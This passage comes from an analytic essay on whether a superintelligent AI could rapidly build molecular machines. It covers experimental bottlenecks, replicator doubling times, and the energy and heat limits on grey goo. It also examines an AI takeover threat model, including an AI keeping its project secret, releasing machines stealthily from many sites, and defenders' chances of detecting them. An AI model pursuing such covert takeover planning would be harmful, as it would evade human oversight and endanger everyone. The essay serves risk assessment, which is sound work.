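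Their case is partly about speed, but they also expect a better mind to learn more from each observation. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. That seems doubtful, since a great many theories fit three frames of a falling apple. An AI with internet access wouldn't need to work out the laws of physics this way, because it could look them up. The general point about evidence is stronger and can be made precise. A test with two possible outcomes can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. If one design in a million works and the designer has no idea which, 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no tests could find it, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

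But the tests have to split the possibilities evenly. Suppose the only available test is to build one design and see whether it works. It will almost certainly fail, and the failure eliminates one candidate out of a million. On average, this test yields about one fifty-thousandth of the information that an even split would. An intelligent experimenter looks for tests that split the possibilities more evenly, but those require instruments that can show what went wrong. CBN's most valuable invention was such an instrument, a microscope that shows the surface after every step.

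Thinking can also reduce how much has to be built. Drexler's rough sketch of a manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* called for about four million atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares report that a similar device, later designed atom by atom, needed only 2,596. If one in every thousand placements went wrong, about 7 per cent of the smaller arms would be flawless, compared with practically none of the larger ones. Nobody has built the smaller arm, so estimates of its performance still rest on calculation.

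### The limits of calculation

The equations that govern chemistry have been known for about a century, but they are hard to solve. Every electron in a molecule repels every other, so the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations such as density functional theory, which the Nanofactory Collaboration used for its tool designs. High-quality calculations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

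In the standard form of the method, the cost rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Suppose a calculation on 100 atoms takes an hour. For Drexler's four-million-atom arm, it would take

(4,000,000 / 100)³ = 6.4 × 10^13 hours

or about 7 billion years. A computer 10,000 times faster would reduce that to 700,000 years. No sensible engineer would attempt this calculation. They would treat most of the arm as an ordinary stiff solid and save the quantum mechanics for the few hundred atoms where a bond forms. Shortcuts like this make the problem manageable, but each one adds an assumption that somebody has to check.

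Accuracy is a more serious limit than cost. The common approximations are often wrong by a tenth of an electronvolt or more, which sounds small. But the rate of a heat-driven reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E:

rate ∝ exp(−E / kT)

At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold, and an error of 0.2 changes it more than 2,000-fold. With the larger error, an engineer might calculate that a tool misplaces one atom in a billion when it actually misplaces about one in 400,000. By the earlier formula, the share of flawless four-million-atom arms would then be about 0.01 per cent instead of 99.6 per cent.

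More accurate methods exist, but the computing time for the usual one rises with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. Programs that learn from existing calculations run much faster but reproduce those calculations' errors. A superintelligence might well invent a better approximation, but it would still need measurements to find out where the new method fails. Results so far are discouraging. The two simulations of the germanium tool disagreed, and the bond energies that Cowie and colleagues calculated differed by less than the method's usual error, so the calculations could not have predicted where the carbon would end up.

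### Work that has to wait for the laboratory

Some failures have nothing to do with quantum mechanics. Years of calculations about the best tool, for example, had not revealed Moriarty's trouble with imaging diamond. A superintelligence might have avoided it by noticing how rarely anyone had published such images. But researchers spend a good deal of laboratory time finding out why the last experiment failed, and the cause may be a dirty sample or a colleague's mistake that no publication mentions.

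Experiments also involve routine work, such as ordering parts, waiting for deliveries, preparing samples and repairing vacuum pumps. An AI that relies on people for this has to work at their speed. A fully automated laboratory would avoid that, but people would have to build it first, which could easily take more than a year. Keeping the project secret would slow both options, because the AI couldn't openly hire hundreds of specialists or explain what the equipment is for.

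A lack of computing power could also hold a superintelligence back. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the first superintelligences, running on the chips then available, may not be clever enough to design molecular machines. They would have to build much more hardware first, which could take many years. Molecular machines might provide that hardware, but the AI would need it to design them. The AI would avoid this problem if better software alone made it clever enough, but nobody knows whether it would.

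Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that title for the mistaken belief that enough intelligence can solve problems like ageing without the slow work of experiment. He argued that no mind could produce a working fusion reactor in a day just by reading everything published about nuclear physics, because some of the necessary facts are not in the literature. He was surely right, but his argument doesn't establish how many experiments a better mind would need.

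In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed five things that limit the returns to extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. Cells divide at their own pace, for example, and particle physicists with no new accelerator have little new data to think about. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways round many of these limits in time, and he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would be an enormous acceleration, but only about a tenfold one, even though Amodei has strong reasons to be optimistic about AI.

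Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast games, which a program can play against itself millions of times at almost no cost, with self-driving cars, which had to gather experience gradually on real roads because mistakes there kill people. Much of their argument concerns safety rules and the habits of organisations, and an AI trying to take over the world could ignore the rules. But it could not learn chemistry the way a program learns Go, because playing against a copy of itself would not reveal how a surface behaves.

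### Twelve years or seven months

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they explain the problem with a three-hour shopping trip: two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes. An even faster car hardly helps, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

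The general formula is

T = T₀ × [(1 − s) / k + s / c]

T₀ is the time the programme would take people, s is the share of that time spent on unavoidable physical work, k is how many times faster the AI thinks, and c is how many times faster it can get the physical work done. Suppose people would need 60 years. If 20 per cent of that is physical work that cannot be sped up, the programme would still take 12 years with infinitely fast thought. If the share is 1 per cent, it would take about seven months. Thinking only 10,000 times faster than people would add about two days in either case, so beyond that speed, faster thinking makes little difference.

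| Physical share of a 60-year programme | Time left with instant thought | Physical work also 10 times faster | Physical work 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 20% | 12 years | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 3 years | 4 months | 11 days |
| 1% | 7 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |

To finish in a month, an AI would have to do the physical work 144 times faster than people if that work made up 20 per cent of the total, but only about seven times faster if it made up 1 per cent.

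Amodei's tenfold acceleration would cut the 60-year programme to six years. Instant thought would give the same speed-up if a tenth of the work were physical. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, the speed-up is twentyfold and the programme takes three years. These are among the bolder forecasts defended at length. Even at those rates the programme would take years, whereas the scenario usually allows months at most.

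Nobody has measured the share for molecular machines. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI replies that people have studied how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for it to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If they couldn't, the estimate would at least show which ability they lacked.

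History doesn't settle the share either. In 1959 Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. More than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card still stores data about 6,000 times less densely than that, based on figures from Yudkowsky and Soares. The engineering has taken far longer than the calculation did, but engineers spent much of that time thinking, and a faster mind would have shortened that part.

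### How far the physical work can shrink

Running many experiments at once saves time only when they don't depend on each other's results. When each generation of machines is used to build the next, every step depends on the one before. If this takes 200 rounds of designing, making and testing, and each round takes a week, the programme lasts almost four years however many laboratories take part. With rounds of a day, it lasts under seven months. Extra laboratories can reduce the number of rounds by trying more options in each, but they can't reduce it to one.

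Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several other ways for thought to save time. An AI could reanalyse old data that already contains the answer, or find a quicker test that is equally reliable. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. If each test is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of 21 tests is right about 97 per cent of the time. If all 21 use the same contaminated chemical, the errors are no longer independent and the repetition achieves little. They also suggest that an AI could run one complicated experiment and rely on its intelligence to untangle the results, or have a laboratory engineer a single bacterium to make a whole set of drugs instead of ordering each drug separately.

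Their last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. Their example is early GPS satellites, which could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. This is easy when there are only two possibilities. A design with five uncertain steps and ten plausible options for each has 100,000 combinations, and covering them all is much harder unless the steps can be checked separately.

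They also cite Einstein as proof that a great thinker needs little data. Careful physicists had good reason to accept general relativity before the 1919 eclipse confirmed it, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein was looking for one simple law that covers everything, whereas someone building a molecular machine already has the law and needs to know what it implies for hundreds of particular reactions on particular surfaces.

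Engineers can patch software after release, but they can't easily fix a space probe after launch, so they do far more of the thinking in advance, and the probe usually works. They can do this because they build it from materials and components that other people have tested for decades. The Human Genome Project shows how research can speed up once people attack the slowest step. It was planned to take fifteen years and finished two years early, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years using better methods and equipment. But reaching that stage took eleven years, and the improvement came partly from machines that somebody had to develop and build.

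Protein folding is Yudkowsky's best precedent. When he first described his route, critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict the way a protein folds without planet-sized computers. Simulating the process atom by atom was far too slow, and theorists had proved that simplified versions of the problem were intractable in the worst case. AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, made accurate predictions without simulating the folding. *AGI Ruin* notes that the objection is less common now. People who argue from the difficulty of quantum chemistry should take this precedent seriously, because an AI may find a pattern that makes the full calculation unnecessary.

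However, AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades, so its speed depended on slow experimental work. No comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis. The CBN operations described earlier add up to 739 attempts, all on silicon, with a small family of tools. *AGI Ruin* itself says that running a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, and concludes that an AI would have to generalise from other things it had learned. Whether it could do so depends on whether ordinary chemistry is similar enough. It may well be for proteins, where data are plentiful, but there are almost no data on the step from a soft machine to the first rigid one.

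Yudkowsky's one-week timeline started when a fast AI could solve protein folding. AlphaFold, a narrow program, has since largely solved it, but the nanomachines in his scenario have not followed. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold cannot plan a research programme, but it suggests that folding was a smaller part of the problem than it seemed in the early versions of the story.

### What AI has done in laboratories

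Recent progress has been fastest where no experiment is necessary, as in mathematics, where an AI can propose an argument, test it and try again without physical work. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain errors. These results make the fast-thinking half of premise 3 much easier to believe, but they provide little evidence about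 the share of physical work.

In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, because its software had misinterpreted the measurements and mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots worked quickly, and the weakness was in interpreting the results, which a more intelligent system could do better.

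In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system that proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for a common form of blindness. Robin suggested the experiments, people carried them out, and Robin analysed the results. The whole project took about two and a half months. The result was promising, but it was in cells, and the drug would still need trials in patients, which thinking can't speed up much.

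OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further in February 2026 by connecting the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of around 6,000 mixtures each, the model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and it cut the cost by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. This is good evidence that an AI can use parallel experiments well, but it is a favourable case because the laboratory already had a working recipe to improve and could test every mixture in the same way. An AI trying to build the first rigid machine from soft parts would have no such recipe.

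A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the thinking from the experiments. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed, very quickly, an insight that the researchers had missed. But the time taken to make the discovery would have to include their four years of work, much as the time taken to develop AlphaFold would include the decades spent determining protein structures. An AI designing an assembler today would have far less experimental work to build on, because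 CBN has only begun to measure the reactions it would need.

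## How fast self-copying machines could spread

Premise 4 is that once a superintelligence has built one machine that can copy itself, such machines would multiply fast enough to matter at planetary scale. Drexler gave an early warning in *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. His readers called this "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) gave it a more exact name, ecophagy, meaning the consumption of the biosphere by self-copying machines, and tried to calculate how quickly it could happen.

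### Ninety-nine doublings

If every machine makes one copy of itself in each doubling time τ and nothing goes wrong, a population that starts with mass M₀ has, after time t, a mass of

M = M₀ × 2^(t/τ)

A self-copying machine of 10^-15 kilograms, about the mass of a bacterium, would need about 99 doublings to match the mass of the carbon in all living things, roughly 5 × 10^14 kilograms. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, expect machines that double every hour. At that rate, 99 doublings would take about four days.

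| Time since the first machine | Total mass |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 micrograms |
| 2 days | 280 grams |
| 3 days | 4,700 tonnes |
| 4 days | 79 billion tonnes |
| 4 days and 3 hours | 630 billion tonnes |

After two days, all the machines would fit in a cup. Most of the growth comes in the last few hours, so the exact target matters little. Using Freitas's estimate of living carbon, which is about twice as large, adds only an hour. Starting with a kilogram of machines instead of a single one shortens the process by about two days. The doubling time matters far more, because the total time is proportional to it. At one doubling a week, the same growth would take almost two years.

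The formula assumes unlimited supplies. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, so by the same arithmetic the descendants of a single bacterium could contain as much carbon as all living things within 33 hours. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without doing this, because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. Estimating how fast any self-copying machine could spread therefore requires knowing what it would run out of, and when.

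### When the sunlight runs out

A machine that builds itself out of air has to split carbon dioxide, which takes at least 33 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it turns into diamond. In the example above, the last doubling adds 2.5 × 10^14 kilograms in an hour. The power needed is

2.5 × 10^14 kg × 3.3 × 10^7 J/kg ÷ 3,600 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 watts

The last hourly doubling would need about 13 times all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, so hourly doubling has to stop before that point. Building the whole mass takes as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about a day, which the machines would need about 11 days to collect if they captured 10 per cent of the sunlight.

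At 10 per cent capture, the machines could add at most about 1.9 billion tonnes an hour. They would reach that limit late on the fourth day, after about 91 doublings, and then grow at that constant rate for most of the remaining 11 days. The energy limit would therefore stretch the whole process from four days to about two weeks, but would not by itself rule the scenario out.

Machines that ate plants would have a second source of energy. Freitas estimates that the living matter on a square metre of land contains about ten times as much usable energy as a full day's sunshine delivers. But diamond stores more energy per unit volume than wood or protein, so he doubts that machines could convert all living carbon into diamond using only the energy in their food.

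### Waste heat

Freitas first considered a case that ignores heat. His smallest plausible replicator, which includes two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. If one such machine began copying itself and its descendants somehow stayed evenly spread through their food, they would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. They would take 76 seconds if each copy took one second, but he thought that copying speed was probably unachievable.

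He then asked where the heat would go. Chemical work wastes energy, and he assumed 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram of new machines, Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to be efficient. The planet can only get rid of this heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's model, the extra heat it can shed at an average surface temperature of T kelvin is

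P = (2.8 × 10^7) T⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17 watts

The last term is the heat from sunlight that the planet already has to radiate away. Faster growth releases more waste heat per second, which makes the planet hotter. The table gives the shortest time the machines could take for their final doubling without heating the planet above a given temperature. The model starts at 281 kelvin because it leaves out the greenhouse effect.

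| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg wasted | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees warmer) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 degrees warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known result comes from the top left of this table. He concluded that ecophagy slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4 degrees, close to what climate scientists could detect immediately, would take about 20 months. This seems too short, because it leaves out the earlier heat-limited doublings, which together take about as long as the last one. Including them brings the total to more than three years. His 300-kelvin case does include the earlier doublings. In that case, the machines multiply freely until they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter, and the last 17 doublings then take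 seven months.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, the programmer who had defended Drexler's diagram of two tools, praised Freitas's numbers but not his conclusions. He pointed out that the 20-month case makes sense only if the machines are trying to go unnoticed until the end, which he found absurd for machines that are eating the biosphere. "Hey, we just lost New York," he wrote, imagining observers who refuse to worry because the temperature has risen only four degrees. He also thought that stealthy machines would be designed to waste less heat. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, seven months would fall to about three weeks.

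Finney was right that the warning time depends heavily on efficiency, but his comparison with plants is one of his weaker supporting points. He noted that, on Freitas's figures, plants already manage 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Nearly all of that energy is stored in the plant, so the figure is a poor guide to how much heat a machine would lose. Nobody has built such a machine, and its waste heat could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

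### Dust, rock and the sea floor

Solar-powered machines would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway. Freitas considered what signs other than heat might reveal them in a scenario he called "grey dust", in which airborne machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen copy themselves using air and sunlight.

His smallest durable design was a sphere with a radius of 275 nanometres that copied itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the dust would dim the sun by 1 per cent after 1.85 days, enough for instruments to detect, and blot it out about three and a half hours later. By then, the machines would have used less than 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the air. After that, they would shade one another and their growth would no longer be exponential. Converting the rest of the carbon would take another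 72 days.

Freitas also considered machines that would multiply somewhere less conspicuous before consuming living things. "Grey plankton" would feed on methane deposits under the sea, which contain about ten times as much carbon as all living things. He calculated that their heat would become detectable after they had used less than a billionth of the carbon available in the ocean. "Grey lichens" would build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other elements in rock. Rock contains almost no usable energy, so they would rely on sunlight. They would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere, even if they started ideally spread across the land.

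### Three hours or thirty days

Each grey dust machine carries a thick graphite shield because a single radiation strike is assumed to disable it. The working core has a radius of only 59 nanometres, so the shield makes up about 99 per cent of the machine. Yudkowsky (2000) objected to the assumption in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, the day after Finney's post, and suggested redoing the calculation for machines that could survive 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds.

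Twenty-five years later, he and Soares call the paper's result a mid-range estimate rather than an upper or lower bound. They think the shortest physically possible time to consume the biosphere, starting with one machine, might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the shield, but removing it would not speed up every stage. By Freitas's formulas, bare 59-nanometre machines would blot out the sun in about 11 hours instead of two days. The next stage would still take 72 days, because it is limited by sunlight, not by the size of the machines. To shorten it, the machines would have to capture more of the light or use less energy per kilogram. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Freitas's dust could darken the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". In his calculation the dust consumes only carbon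 from the air, although a long enough darkness would kill most plants anyway.

Three hours looks too short for the descendants of a single machine to spread worldwide. They would have to travel at more than five times the speed of sound to reach the far side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, consuming the biosphere that fast would also heat the surface above 1,000 kelvin and burn the biomass before the machines could use it. Thirty days is much easier to defend. Freitas calculated that the wind would take about that long to carry machines around the world from one release site, and the energy calculation above gave two weeks.

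### Scarce elements and bad copies

Drexler's published designs use eight main elements, some of which are rare in living things. Sulphur makes up about 4 to 8 per cent of the weight of the designs that Freitas examined, but only 0.2 per cent of the weight of a human body. A machine that had to collect this much sulphur from its food could take up to 41 times longer to copy itself. At that rate, a doubling that would otherwise take an hour would take almost two days, and 99 doublings would take more than five months. A superintelligent designer would presumably avoid sulphur, and one existing design, a fine-motion controller, is already 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. But avoiding an element also rules out some of the chemistry available for making parts.

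Copying errors could slow growth much more. Suppose each of the 70 million atoms in Freitas's replicator requires one placement, and any mistake ruins the copy. With one error in 100 million placements, about half the copies work, and the population takes 1.7 copying cycles to double. With one error in 10 million, only about one copy in 1,100 works, and doubling takes roughly 760 cycles. That is about a month at one cycle an hour, and many of the machines might wear out first. Some mistakes would be harmless, as with the arms discussed earlier, so real designs could tolerate somewhat higher error rates. Even so, CBN's runs of successes are far too short to show that such a machine would work.

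Machines outdoors would also have to compete with existing life. Freitas estimated that they would need to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year just to outpace its regrowth. Machines that doubled every hour could easily do this, but regrowth could stop slower ones. Drexler argued in *Engines* that artificial leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and an inedible machine made of diamond would have an advantage over anything that microbes can digest. But microbes already live nearly everywhere there is energy to collect. The machine would have to copy itself from whatever it found there while withstanding the water, dirt and stray molecules that Jones worried about.

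Dispersal is a smaller problem for an AI that plans ahead. Ten thousand evenly spaced release sites would cut Freitas's estimate of a month to about six hours. Ordinary aircraft could carry the machines to those sites, though this would take time and might attract attention.

### Could anyone stop them?

Freitas was fairly optimistic about defence. He thought defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare ahead of time, would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and would only need to wreck complex machines, which is easier than building them. Against grey dust, he proposed dropping 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites. These robots, which could not copy themselves, would spread a net with holes less than half a micron wide over the whole planet and sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. To protect living things, he imagined 10^21 microscopic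 inspectors that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year.

Finney replied that such inspectors would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built them. Freitas had assumed that the defenders had an immune system for the entire planet, while the attackers wasted heat because their technology was immature. Yudkowsky added that military replicators would be unlikely to stay put while someone swept them into nets. He compared Freitas's analysis to concluding that the internet is secure because a computer's transistors reject wrong passwords almost perfectly.

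Defence looks even harder in the digital god scenario. Freitas relied on defenders with nanotechnology "of comparable sophistication", but in this scenario the AI usually has the only assemblers, so everyone else would have to respond with ordinary weapons and factories. They might still notice the machines, since some of his warning signs, such as dimmer sunlight and unexplained heat, can be detected without nanotechnology. He recommended constant infrared monitoring by satellite and an international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves. In their later book, Freitas and Merkle argued against banning molecular nanotechnology, because they expected a ban to fail and to hold back responsible groups working on defences the most.

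### Factories that cannot run wild

Phoenix and Drexler argued in their 2004 paper on desktop factories, "Safe exponential manufacturing", that highly productive molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators. A fixed nanofactory can make the parts of another factory, but it cannot move around, digest plants or evolve.

The extra equipment a replicator needs to operate outdoors would make it worse at manufacturing, so companies would have no commercial reason to develop one. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics allows such machines and wanted governments to prohibit them, but they were more worried about nanotechnology in an arms race.

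Freitas and Merkle describe a simple system in which two surfaces face each other and a tiny robotic arm on one assembles an arm on the other. The number of arms doubles each round until both surfaces are full. But the arms cannot make their own parts, power or control signals, so cutting off any of these stops the growth. Freitas and Merkle call this the "vitamin architecture" because the machine needs ingredients it cannot make, just as a body needs vitamins.

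Phoenix and Drexler's argument implies that an accident is much less likely, because carelessly running a factory would not produce grey goo. But an AI could still build a free-roaming replicator deliberately if it solved the additional engineering problems. It might not need one, because fixed factories can also multiply quickly. If a one-kilogram nanofactory doubled every three hours, there would be about a million tonnes of factories after 30 doublings, which would take less than four days. The next doubling would require another million tonnes of purified chemicals, about as much material as the world's plastics industry produces in a day. From then on, growth would depend on how fast the AI could take over or rebuild the chemical industry, which would be much easier to notice than the spread of dust-like replicators.

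### Robots that build robots

Self-copying machines don't have to be microscopic. The anonymous paper *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that factories full of ordinary robots could do much of what assemblers are supposed to do. It cites an estimate by the LessWrong contributor Carl Feynman that such factories could double in number in about five weeks. That is slow compared with bacteria, but at that rate the number of factories would grow about 1,400 times in a year and 2.6 billion times in three.

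In *The Industrial Explosion*, a post from the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) expect slower growth, in three stages. AIs would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with existing physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology would come last. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

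Living things suggest how fast the last stage might be. Many algae double in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two hours. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that some animals, such as fruit flies, double in one to three days using only air and simple food, and suggested that an AI could control artificial versions by radio. Other readers replied that real fruit flies do nothing useful to an AI. To replace industry, an AI would need either much more capable flies or some way for millions of them to combine into larger machines without overheating. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible doubling time, so biology does not set an upper limit, just as the cheetah's speed does not limit how fast cars can go.

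| System | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fast bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Drexler's nanofactory, supplied with chemicals | under 3 hours | about a day |
| Most algae | 10 to 20 hours | 4 to 8 days |
| Small animals | 1 to 3 days | 10 days to a month |
| Robot factories, on Carl Feynman's estimate | 5 weeks | a year |
| Robot factories, on Hadshar and Davidson's estimate | about a year | 10 years |
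| World economy growing at 3 per cent a year | 23 years | over 200 years |

The robot estimates differ by a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how much of the economy a robot factory would have to copy. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of machine shops. A good machine shop can make most of the parts for another, but this doesn't show that industrial self-copying is near, because shops buy much of what they need from a world economy that makes it far more quickly. Another reader guessed that a shop working alone would need about five years to copy itself, even if someone else supplied the electronics, hard cutting tools and perhaps the bearings. Making these supplied parts, the shop's vitamins, requires chip plants, steelworks and mines, each with many suppliers of its own.

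Existing robot production has the same kind of dependence. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months from a tiny base, while output of ordinary robotic arms took about eight years to double. Most components would not limit production. Cameras and batteries already exist in enormous numbers, but the world makes only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

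They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they don't estimate what a superintelligence could do. But their figures still make a five-week doubling time hard to believe for the first few generations. By those figures, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China even with unlimited money, and over two years in most Western countries. An AI with robot labour would have to build the factory at least five times faster, and the gearbox plants, steelworks and mines too.

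## Whether control of matter would repair ecosystems

Premise 5 is that whoever controls the machines can remake the world as it wishes. In the benevolent version of the scenario, the AI wants clean rivers, a stable climate and healthy forests, and gets them. But even if the first four premises are true, and a well-meaning superintelligence has all the molecular machines it wants and can put atoms where it likes, it would need more than that to repair an ecosystem. It would also have to process enormous quantities of air, water and soil, know what condition the ecosystem should be in, and know how to get it there. The stories tend to treat all of these abilities as one.

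### What the proponents promised

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler looked forward to "planet-mending machines". A poison like dioxin is harmful only because of how its atoms are arranged, so a machine could make it harmless by rearranging them. Lead is harmful in itself, so machines would collect it and build it back into the rocks it came from. Solar-powered devices would take carbon dioxide out of the air and grow roots deep enough to return the carbon to old coal seams. Squirrel-sized robots would eat litter, and bigger ones would thin overgrown forests.

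In the chapter "Restoring the Environment" of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit imagined an artificial tree with solar panels above ground and tubes below that soak up toxic chemicals and break them down. They also proposed "ecosystem protectors" against invasive species, devices the size of an insect or a microbe. When one bumped into an animal or plant on its list, it would check the DNA and then kill or sterilise the intruder. The devices would wear out after a set time and could not copy themselves. They admitted that molecular machines cannot make nuclear waste harmless, because rearranging atoms leaves their nuclei unchanged.

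In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to clean up the environment, but no such tools exist yet.

Much of this is reasonable at the scale of molecules. Drexler argued that anything able to poison a cell must be able to touch the cell's molecular machinery, so other molecular machinery could touch the poison too. Difficulties appear when the quantities are large, as in Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit's plan for the ozone layer. Solar-powered balloons the size of pollen grains would each carry a speck of sodium up to the stratosphere, combine it with ozone-destroying chlorine to make ordinary salt, then collapse and fall.

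A floating balloon 30 microns across can weigh no more than the air it displaces, which at 20 kilometres is about 1.3 × 10^-15 kilograms, roughly the mass of a bacterium. If half of that weight is sodium, removing the 3 million tonnes or so of chlorine in the stratosphere would take about 3 × 10^24 balloons. Together they would weigh only 4 million tonnes, but if they were all up at once, they would have enough area to shade the whole planet four times over. Balloons ten centimetres across would shade only about 0.1 per cent of the planet. Simpler methods might exist, according to the proposal. Governments were already using one, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer over most of the world should recover by about 2040.

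### Two novels about remaking the world

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, an AI suddenly gains the power to manipulate matter and energy at will. It uses this power to move humanity into an artificial world where nobody can come to harm, according to TV Tropes' plot summary. The power comes from invented physics rather than molecular machines, and Williams explains in a technical note to the novel that he assumed whatever physics the plot needed. The AI's chips signal to one another faster than light through a "Correlation Effect", and the universe turns out to be a big computer that the AI can hack. In Williams's 1982 outline, people took a couple of thousand years to get from the first discovery to the second. He shortened this when he wrote the book, so its pace is no evidence about how fast a real AI could work.

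The AIs in Williams's novel obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid harming a human or letting one come to harm. In an early chapter, a sceptical reporter suggests that a prototype would sooner die than hurt a fly. The prototype answers that it would accept destruction to save a human, but not to save a fly. An AI with these laws would have no reason to preserve a marsh unless people needed it.

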